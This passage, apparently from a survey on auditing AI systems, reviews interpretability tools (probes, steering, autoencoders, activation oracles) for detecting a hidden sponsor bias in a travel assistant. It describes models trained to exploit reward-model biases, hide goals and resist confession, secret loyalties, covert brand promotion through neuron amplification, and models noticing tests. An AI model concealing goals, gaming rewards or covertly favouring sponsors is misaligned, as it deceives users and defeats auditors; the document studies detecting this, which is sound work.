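Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions between the two extremes:

*w*(*λ*) ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ Δ*μ*

Δ*μ* is the difference of means, Σ describes how the activations vary within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. With a small *λ*, the direction gives less weight to noisy numbers, as a probe does. With a very large *λ*, it becomes the difference of means. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers matched the directions by how much each changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

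In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best directions for detecting truthfulness and positive sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89. The directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, though other directions did better. The general pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

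In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) also found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, logistic probes were better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations in new kinds of data, while differences of means were better at steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, the third behaviour tested. The researchers suspect their data caused the reversal, because the sycophantic and candid replies differed mostly in the last word, and averaging over the whole reply diluted that difference in some of the steering directions.

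They also measured the effect of steering in two ways, and the results often disagreed. They asked the steered model whether a transcript showed the behaviour, and they had a second model score the steered model's own replies. In high-stakes conversations, the strongest steering moved the model's judgement of the transcript by more than the full difference between low and high stakes, but the score for its own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. An auditor should therefore measure which flight the steered model recommends, and not rely on whether it describes an answer as biased.

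Steering along a direction that detects a concept well can have the opposite of the intended effect. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) describes a direction in a Qwen model that recognised wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97. Adding it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking, and subtracting it made them more so. The researchers found inverted directions like this for all 15 combinations of model and concept they examined. They could often identify them without generating any text, by checking whether steering made later attention heads look as if the concept were present or absent. Using this check to correct the sign of inverted directions improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

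The auditor also can't use the distance between the two groups of activations to predict whether steering will work. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), that distance explained 0.2% of the variation in steering success across 50 behaviours. So if removing a probe's direction doesn't lower the rate of Solvane recommendations, the auditor should try the difference of means, other layers and the opposite sign before concluding that the clause had no effect.

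### Amplifying a brand's neurons

The same techniques can put a commercial bias into a model. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a chatbot company sell advertisers a boost to the neurons associated with their brand. A neuron here is a single number inside the operation that transforms each token's vector separately.

To find a brand's neurons, the researchers write unfinished sentences that its name would naturally complete, such as "For a reliable flight on a major US carrier, I would book" for Delta. They use integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the name's log-probability, average over several such sentences, and subtract the neuron's average contribution to competing brands, which removes neurons that promote airlines in general. They rank the remaining neurons and multiply the activations of the top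 *k* by an amplification factor while the model writes its answer. They then scale the whole activation vector back to its original length, because boosting several brands at once can otherwise make the text collapse.

Yun and colleagues tested 100 pairs of brands on three small models, Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Llama-3-8B, amplifying between 0 and 800 neurons per brand. They also tested 20 groups of three brands on the Qwen model. The more of a brand's neurons they amplified, the more often the model mentioned that brand. Amplifying a competitor's neurons had a smaller effect. Doubling the activations worked best. In a test on 30 pairs, factors of 1.5 or less had a weak effect, while a factor of 3 often made the model repeat the brand's name over and over.

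In one example, a user asks where to donate after seeing news of a humanitarian crisis. With no neurons amplified, the model mentions the Red Cross briefly. With 200 amplified, at a price of 0.372 in the simulated auction, it gives more detail and links to the charity's website. With 700 amplified, at a price of 0.4191, it mentions the charity much earlier in the answer.

The main results count mentions rather than recommendations, and the published charts rescale the counts so that the largest increase equals 1. The results therefore show that changing more neurons increases mentions, but not how many more users would be recommended the sponsor.

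If a travel company used this method for Solvane, its system prompt would contain no sponsorship clause, and the model's stored weights would be the same as everyone else's. An auditor who deleted sentences from the prompt would find nothing. Paired runs would still work, but only if the auditor knew about the amplification and the company let them switch it off.

The experiment shows that amplifying these neurons is enough to promote a brand, but not that a model that already favours a brand does so through them. The clause might work in another way, such as by making price seem less important, and amplifying the Solvane neurons would still have raised the airline's score.

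To connect the neurons to a particular bias, the auditor needs to know how much the clause changes their activity. Suppose that doubling their activity raises Solvane's log-odds by 3, but the clause raises their activity by 5%. If the effect is roughly proportional, the clause raises the log-odds by about 0.15 through these neurons, which is 8% of its total effect of 1.88. The auditor can check this by resetting the neurons to their levels in the run without the clause and measuring how far the recommendation rate falls.

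Similar text is weak evidence of a similar cause. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) concludes that steering and prompting change a model's behaviour through different mechanisms. Yet when steering did not target particular parts of the model, the replies did not differ significantly from a prompted model's on four of the six features measured.

### Models that notice steering

Tests that change activations usually assume that the model can't detect the change. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and to name the concept it represented. They used 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1%. None of the trained models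 raised a false alarm in the main test.

The models had learned to detect certain kinds of vector rather than interference in general. A trained Gemma model correctly did not report 94% of random vectors of equal length. It also missed nearly all concept vectors computed by methods that gave quite different directions from those in its training. It detected almost none of the vectors added at the weakest strength, but more than 90% of those added at twice the standard strength.

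Noticing the steering did not help the models resist it. In five models, vectors that pushed towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training than before. Some of this increase may come from general damage to the models. The training also raised the Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without steering, and lowered Gemma's score on a maths test from 82.8% to 13.0%.

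A model being audited could recognise the test and change its recommendation in response. The low detection rates before training suggest this is unlikely in models like these, but a company could train a model to notice steering and recommend the cheaper flight whenever it does. The experiment covered only added vectors, so it doesn't show whether a model could learn to notice that an auditor had removed a direction or copied in activations from another run.

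## Turning activations into written descriptions

To train a probe or build a sponsor direction, an auditor needs examples of the incentive. An auditor who has never heard of Solvane's deal with the travel company has no such examples. The incentive might be a line about commission on a web page the assistant fetched, or a habit that training created by accident. The auditor would benefit from a tool that describes the activations in ordinary words without requiring the auditor to name a suspected incentive. Researchers call a model that writes such descriptions a verbalizer.

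Before release, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran a verbalizer over five such conversations. In each one, its descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model began writing it. In the Russian case, this started before the user mentioned vodka, the one obvious cue. The team suspected the cause was faulty training examples, in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not, and later found some. They doubt they could have thought of the right question to ask a more targeted tool.

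### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

The verbalizer in that investigation was half of a natural language autoencoder. The other half is a reconstructor, and both start as copies of the model under study, the target (the reconstructor keeps only the earlier layers). The verbalizer receives one activation vector *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs *z*. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the average error

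*E* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

where *ĥ*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *E* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Nobody has to label what an activation means, so researchers can train the pair on almost any text. But an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. Training on these guesses brought the pair's score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8 by rewarding descriptions that led to good reconstructions.

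One of their experiments used an incentive much like a sponsorship clause. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but almost always gave an even one when it was included, and never mentioned the reward. The written descriptions of its activations did mention the reward, and suggested that the model was weighing odd and even answers.

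The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one token, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations at that token. Odd answers became more common, and adding a random vector instead had a smaller effect. Because the token was part of the line of code, this was close to rewriting the prompt. The result is good evidence that the description captured what the model had read there, but weaker evidence about how the model weighed the reward against the request. The behaviour was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

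### True themes and false details

The descriptions contain many false claims, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. An auditor should therefore give more weight to ten descriptions that mention a preferred airline than to one that mentions a 20% commission.

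That may be because an inaccurate description can still lead to a good reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, and that a wrong description can contain enough too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one released autoencoder by comparing how closely the reconstructor could reproduce the real activation from different descriptions. The verbalizer's own description gave a closer reconstruction than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it did better than a copy of itself with one claim falsified only 60.2% of the time. That rate is hard to distinguish from chance, given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points.

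So for the Lisbon request, the reconstructor might rebuild the activation almost equally well from "the operator prefers Solvane" as from "the operator prefers Norrick." Training would then do little to make the verbalizer name the right airline.

### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle answers a question about activations instead of describing them freely. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four target models to do this. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers add an activation *v* from the target to the oracle's own activation *h*:

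*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the existing one. The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the target's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one high-end processor.

In the test closest to a hidden clause, the prompt contained an instruction in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. The target had learned to follow the instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. When models were trained to hint at a secret word but never say it, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method.

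Oracle answers are often guesses, and they rarely indicate uncertainty. The question itself can also supply material for a guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by about ten points. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An auditor who asks "Is the assistant favouring a sponsor?" should ask the same question about activations from runs without the clause, to measure how often the answer is still yes.

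Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some oracles answered "No" to almost every question. On a sycophancy test, one oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, which is chance. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the questions whose correct answer was "Yes" from those whose correct answer was "No" with an AUROC of 0.83, so the auditor should record those scores as well as the answer.

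Sampling an oracle repeatedly and checking whether its answers agree also helps. In a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but fewer than a fifth of the cases remained. Their improved training made oracles less vague and less likely to make things up, but the researchers report that the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

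### Listing the instructions

A system prompt usually contains many instructions, and a short description may cover only the most prominent. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer to list every instruction. PRISM reads the activations of Qwen3.5-9B at the last 128 tokens of its reply and writes one bullet point per instruction. It receives no question and no activations from the prompt, so information about any instruction it lists correctly must have been present in the reply's activations.

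PRISM first learned from about 280,000 prompts with lists of their instructions. Then came reinforcement learning, in which a judge model scored each list:

reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

Coverage is the share of the real instructions that appear in the list, and hallucination is the share of bullet points with no basis in the prompt or the reply. The length penalty discourages both padding and cramming many instructions into one bullet point.

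The training data contained no hidden goals or planted instructions, but half of the 1,000 test cases did. In one, the system prompt told an academic adviser to steer students towards a "Fast-Track" programme by presenting every alternative as a path to failure, and to hide this bias. In another, a note planted in a meeting transcript told the assistant to present one company's software as superior. The table shows the share of these instructions that each method recovered.

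| Method | Hidden goal in the system prompt | Instruction planted in a document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading only the reply | 55.6% | 53.6% |
| Activation oracle for the same target | 43.6% | 46.0% |
| PRISM before reinforcement learning | 82.4% | 52.0% |
| PRISM | 82.8% | 65.2% |

A reader with no access to activations could infer more than half of the covert instructions from the reply, and did better than the oracle. PRISM may also have beaten GPT-5.5 partly because it had trained on hundreds of thousands of instruction lists, so a text-only model with the same training would be a fairer comparison. The test prompts were also short, with five to seven instructions and up to about 1,000 tokens each.

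Gressel and colleagues describe the lists as the instructions steering the model, but one of their examples contradicts this. A user asked for software to get around Instagram's official interface, and the model refused. PRISM still listed all seven parts of the request. The researchers count this as a strength, since an auditor may want to know what someone asked for. But it means a bullet point reading "recommend the partner airline" could also appear when the assistant had recommended Norrick.

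### Reading activations or guessing from the text

A verbalizer is itself a language model with broad knowledge of the world. If it can infer the target's input from the activations, it can make up a plausible account of the target's reasoning. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods for this problem: Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a model without special training, and LatentQA, which activation oracles build on.

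On questions such as which currency a country uses, a LatentQA verbalizer based on Llama was right 64% of the time on average, and so was the same Llama model when it was given the original text and no activations. With a Ministral model, accuracy was 68% using the text alone and 61% using the verbalizer. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as the LatentQA verbalizer on most kinds of question. These tests therefore can't show whether a verbalizer gets any information from activations beyond what is in the input text.

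For a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned a target on biographies of fictional people and gave it prompts that mentioned only a name. The LatentQA verbalizer named the person's country correctly 72% of the time when the country matched what the name suggested. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the countries among the people, and to zero when they used made-up countries. They also tried the reverse, with verbalizers trained on the biographies and a target that wasn't. The verbalizers gave answers that matched the biographies 12% to 50% of the time, though they would have scored zero if they had reported only what was in the activations.

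Later work has partly answered the objection. With open-weight models, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles got facts about fictional people right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training. With Claude Haiku 3.5, they were right 35% of the time. These oracles had never trained on activations from the models that knew the biographies. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each copy even though all three were given the same text, so it could not have got those answers from the text.

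Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their descriptions with other methods. When Opus 4.6 ignored the output of a rigged calculator, the descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also suggested that the model often suspected it was being tested without saying so. These signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards that belief, and stayed as common or became less common when they made the test prompts more realistic. These checks support particular findings, but the published cases may be among the more successful ones.

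In another test, AI agents with access to an autoencoder could uncover a goal that researchers had trained into a model, even without the model's training data. The text used to train the autoencoder never mentioned the goal. But the autoencoder's verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so the goal had been trained into its weights too. Descriptions that mentioned the goal might therefore have come from either the activations or the verbalizer's weights. To tell which, an auditor could run the same verbalizer on activations from a version of the model without the goal.

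### Whether the pressure changed the answer

In August 2026, a small independent study addressed the Lisbon user's question. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* (Sood, 2026) audited two small released autoencoders, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. Each model answered each question twice, once without pressure and once with pressure towards a particular option. The pressure was an opinion from an invented person, a claim that most people chose that option, or four example questions whose answers were all the same letter. Sood called a trial "swayed" if the answer changed to the favoured option.

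The main set was 200 opinion-survey questions, which have no correct answer, so a model that changed its answer could not be correcting a mistake. The verbalizer described the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered. Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the descriptions and tested it on questions it had not seen.

The classifier identified the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92. But its AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.60, barely above chance, for predicting whether the pressure had changed the answer. The table compares the descriptions with other ways of predicting this.

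| Pressure | Description | Model's answer alone | Probe on the activation | Probe on a single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented person's opinion | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 | 0.490 |
| "Most people chose this" | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 | 0.765 |

The descriptions were no better than knowing which option the model had picked. The probes, which were trained on labels from the paired runs and reduce each activation to one number, beat the descriptions by under 0.1 for the invented person and by 0.28 for the claim about most people. The comparison shows that the verbalizer had received information that Sood's classifier could not find in the descriptions. It doesn't show that probes are better monitors in general, because these probes had the advantage of being trained for exactly this question.

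The descriptions may have contained some of the information in a form the classifier didn't detect. A description might mention that a survey favoured option C and, elsewhere, that the model was about to answer C. A person would notice the match, but a classifier that only weighs words might not detect it. The match would help rule out cases where the model resisted the pressure, but it wouldn't show whether the model switched to C because of the survey or would have answered C anyway.

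Scores were much better, at 0.83 to 0.92, on sycophancy questions in which a user with a short biography states an opinion. Sood thinks this set is simply easier. Its 10,000 rows repeat only 32 distinct claims, so the wording overlaps heavily. The pressure also worked in 47% of trials, compared with 6% to 23% on the survey questions.

Sood argues that a verbalizer leaves the influence out because training never rewarded including it. To test this, he added a sentence to 200 descriptions per model stating whether the user's opinion had influenced the model. If that fact were useful for reconstruction, a true sentence should have helped the reconstructor more than a false one. It didn't, and both made the reconstruction worse than an unrelated sentence did.

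This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Denamganaï's reconstructor could barely distinguish true from false for any single claim, so Sood's result may reflect a general weakness and have little to do with influence. Sood also ran the test on the sycophancy questions, where the descriptions had predicted the influence fairly well, so there was less of a gap to explain.

Sood had planned to use a language model to judge the descriptions, as many studies do, but the judge failed a basic check. He added a word to the description of every swayed trial and to none of the others, then asked the judge to pick the swayed trial from each pair. Spotting the word would have given a perfect score. The judge got 43.0% right for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. A description may therefore contain signs of a sponsor even if such a judge finds none.

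Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar result with a different test. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. Some of the model's wrong answers depended on the square, and others would have been the same without it. A judge, given 48 labelled examples, had to use descriptions of the activation at the last square to tell the two groups apart. The judge's score stopped improving after the first fifth of the autoencoder's training. Reading more layers, adding information from earlier tokens and penalising false claims improved scores on most of the researchers' other tests but not on this one.

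Bazzani and Mossing consider three reasons a description might lack useful information: the activations may not contain it, training may not reward it, or the verbalizer may not yet have learned to express it. They suspect that the activations contain little about the influence of hints. Results from probes suggest otherwise, at least for some kinds of influence. Sood's reached 0.859, and Mirtaheri and Belkin's separated driven from coincidental answers well for two of three models. The position of the activations may matter, because those probes read them where the model was about to answer or had finished reasoning, whereas the black square came earlier.

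Bazzani and Mossing base their suspicion on *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents predicted whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. With only the transcript, the agents scored an AUROC of about 0.8. Tools that read activations, including autoencoders, did not improve the score for either target model, and one agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worse with some of them. An auditor could therefore learn about as much without these tools by showing the Lisbon conversation to a capable model and asking what would happen without the clause, though running the request without the clause would be better still.

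### When the clause is in plain sight

The travel company's auditor can already read the Solvane clause, so a description that mentions a partner airline is informative mainly when it comes from a later token, such as the one just before the airline's name. The auditor would still need to check that such mentions are rare in runs without the clause, and that the verbalizer isn't producing them just because it inferred what the prompt said.

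To connect the mentions to the recommendation, the auditor could use paired runs to sort Solvane recommendations into driven and coincident ones, then compare the descriptions. If the partnership appears in 80% of both groups, the auditor can't use a mention of it to tell whether it mattered. Sood's results suggest this may well happen.

An autoencoder allows a more direct test, similar to the experiment with odd and even numbers. The auditor could change "the partner airline comes first" to "all airlines count equally" in a description, reconstruct activations from both versions, and add the difference to the model's activations. Unlike finding a sponsor direction, this doesn't require collecting paired prompts, but it needs the same controls. In a simpler experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change the planned rhyme in a poem by editing a description, and succeeded only about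 half the time.

It is better to ask an activation oracle "Why did the assistant choose this flight?" than "Did the sponsor influence the choice?", because the second question suggests an answer. As with the assistant's own explanations, the auditor should compare the oracle's answer with an outside model's, but this time the outside model should have read the whole prompt.

PRISM would probably list the clause whether or not the assistant had followed it. PRISM also missed about 40% of all the instructions in its tests with hidden goals, so if it left out the customer's tight budget, that would be only weak evidence about what drove the recommendation.

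Descriptions may be more useful for finding out what else the clause changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of copies trained to keep a secret word, and had a verbalizer describe each difference. For most copies, the description revealed the word. An auditor could try the same with activations from runs with and without the clause. The description might mention the partnership, which the auditor already knows about. If it instead mentioned a customer who values comfort over price, that would suggest the clause had changed how the model represented the customer. The auditor could test this by patching the activations at the words "tight budget".

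The computation required limits how widely a company could use these methods. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. For a disputed recommendation, the auditor could describe a few dozen tokens around the airline's name. But if the incentive is in a sentence nobody suspects, on a page the assistant fetched much earlier, the auditor may not know which tokens to choose.

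## Audits for goals trained into a model

Suppose the travel company's system prompt never mentions a partner, but a developer trained the preference for Solvane into the model. The auditor can no longer get a run without the preference by changing the prompt, and usually only the developer could make a version of the model without it.

The auditor may also not know what to look for. The model might favour an airline, a hotel chain or a government, perhaps only when advising business travellers. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors who could only exchange text with a model did not detect a trained-in loyalty unless they knew whom the model favoured, and rarely detected it even when they knew.

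Such an audit therefore begins with a search for any unusual behavior. To test how well these searches work, researchers have trained hidden goals into models and asked other people, or AI agents, to find the goals.

### A model that pleased its graders

Developers often train chat models using a reward model, a second model that scores answers by imitating human judgements. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model can learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden goal of exploiting such mistakes.

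The researchers generated fake news articles, paper abstracts and company memos about 52 invented biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate, for example, and mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers trained the model on the documents, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the biases but not the other five. One of the 47 was a supposed bias against answers that admit to such flaws, so the same rewards taught the model to conceal what it was doing. The researchers also trained it to resist questions designed to make it confess.

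The model exploited the five held-out biases much more often after the second stage than before it. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this increase. In another test, the researchers placed a news article about a new bias, such as a preference for code blocks, among unrelated articles in the prompt, then asked about one of the unrelated articles. The trained model tended to follow the new bias in its answer, and did so more often when the article attributed the bias to reward models than when it attributed one to mathematicians or academic reviewers. These results are good evidence that the model had a general goal of doing whatever it had read that reward models prefer.

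An auditor could adapt the test with the articles to the travel assistant. If an article announcing Norrick as the developer's new partner made the assistant favour Norrick, but an article about Norrick's partnership with an unrelated company did not, the assistant would have a goal of favouring the developer's partners in general. That goal could affect products that never appeared in its training. If the assistant kept favouring Solvane whatever the articles said, a narrower habit would be the more likely explanation.

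### What four teams could find

Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about its goal. The teams first looked for anything concerning. In a second stage, they were then to explain one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list any behaviours with the same cause. This habit was one of the five held-out biases. Three teams uncovered the goal before reaching the second stage.

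| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | How the team found the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | A feature for reward-model biases |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 | Odd behaviours seen in chat, then the same kind of feature |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Answers that the team had begun for the model, then a keyword search |
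| 4 | The model's text output only | Over 70 | Did not find it |

Team 3 used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. The team's opening was a private note about what the model should remember "not to mention". One continuation named chocolate and another named reward models. For one such opening, 11% of the continuations mentioned reward models or the training that uses them, even though the model had been trained to resist such attacks. The team was about to search the training data for "reward model" when it found the fake documents through an invented name that recurred in them.

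All three successful teams eventually found the fake documents, which made up 0.01% of the main body of training text they received. Once they knew about the documents, listing the biases was easy. Team 4, like a regulator with only a chat window, had neither the training data nor the weights, and it identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Because it lacked both, it is unclear which it needed more. The task was possible without either, because the model would describe all 52 biases if asked about the fictional Oxford study that had supposedly discovered them.

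The game was also easier than a real audit because the training data described the hidden goal in plain words. A developer who wanted a model to favour Solvane might train it on thousands of answers flattering to Solvane without ever writing down the reason.

### Searching features and searching text

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, which suggests that looking inside the model helped. The team's one active member gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features became active. One of those features was also active on the fake documents. Researchers label a feature using the texts that activate it most, so finding this feature led the team to the documents.

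Marks and colleagues later found that they could have done this without the model. They used semantic search, which uses a small separate network to turn each text into a vector and then finds the texts whose vectors are close to the query's. When they used the same sentence as the query, one of the fake documents ranked 20th. So the feature may have detected only that the sentence and the document were both about AI behaviour, which is not hidden knowledge.

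Other comparisons favoured the sparse autoencoder. When the query was an example of the biased behaviour, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate, semantic search usually failed. The feature for reward-model biases did become active on such examples. In an answer about wedding rings that gave the atomic number of gold for no good reason, it ranked 18th of a million features by total activity. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. Of the 83 features active there in more than 90% of ordinary chats, two concerned reward-model biases. (They had the idea of looking there only after noticing one of these features.)

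For the travel assistant, the equivalent would be a feature for paid partnerships that is active while the model praises Solvane, even though the prompt never mentions one. A text search for similar passages would mostly return ordinary flight advice.

Training a model to conceal its goal also limits which methods work. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. In the original study, asking the model to continue plain text about "the assistant" exposed the biases in 11.4% of attempts, and letting it write the user's messages exposed them in 1.2%. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero once the model was trained to conceal the goal.

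One feature, however, was active both on the fake documents and at the words where the model applied a bias, such as when it gave a country's population in brackets or added a film recommendation. The sparse autoencoder came from the original Llama model and had not been trained on those documents. But in that original model the feature mostly responds to chemistry and technology, so its label would not have pointed an auditor to reward models. The replication did not include a blind game, and its authors are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

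### Auditing agents

Audits by people are hard to repeat because someone who has learned the hidden goal can't search for it afresh, but an AI agent can start over each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an investigator agent that could chat with the model from the four-team game, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

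Extra attempts alone could explain the gain, since four independent attempts with a 13% chance of success each would include at least one success 43% of the time. Pooling is still useful because it helps pick out the right finding from the wrong ones. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to success in this game, but the researchers had also used the game to develop the agent, which may have inflated the results.

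In one published example, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model's advice. An auditor of the travel assistant would hope to do much the same, using the tool to form a suspicion and ordinary questions to check it.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One model with one hidden goal is a narrow basis for judging tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, to produce 56 test models. One behaviour is self-promotion, in which the model summarises information in ways that flatter itself. Another is a secret loyalty to Russia, whose interests the model slightly favours in policy discussions. None of the behaviours is a preference for a sponsor's product, though a subtle bias towards one party is similar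 in form.

The four training methods combine two choices. The researchers taught each behaviour using either transcripts of a model behaving that way or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the model not to confess, either by imitating discreet answers alone or by also penalising confessions. Adding penalties was more effective, and models trained that way confessed on only 1% to 2% of test prompts, according to the blog post that introduced AuditBench.

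An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and finished every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if at least one guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The model continues many plain texts that the helper wrote | 58.0% |
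| User sampling, with a helper model | The model writes the user's messages in many settings | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The model continues many answers that the helper began | 51.6% |
| Earlier automated audits | The agent reads summaries of 50 test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent sees extra replies steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. The five tools that do, including sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then to imitate discreet answers. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on transcripts instead of documents, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with penalties for confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the internal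 tools than with chat alone.

Chatting with the model was enough to detect behaviours that appear in nearly every answer, such as self-promotion. It often missed the secret loyalty, which only comes up in certain conversations. A preference for Solvane would also come up only in certain conversations, so an auditing agent that never asked about flights would not see it.

These success rates don't measure false alarms, since every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior and the agent always makes ten guesses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

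### Why accurate tools often didn't help

Some of the models in AuditBench criticise AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder tool listed features active on 50 general questions. Several concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with prefilling using a helper model.

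The other model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Letting the model write the user's messages helped the agent discover this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on versions without the penalties for confessing. No internal tool helped. The model's invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tried the same question with different employers and saw the favouritism. A travel assistant trained on flattering answers about Solvane might similarly invent customers who want to fly from Chicago to Lisbon, if most of its training examples were about that route.

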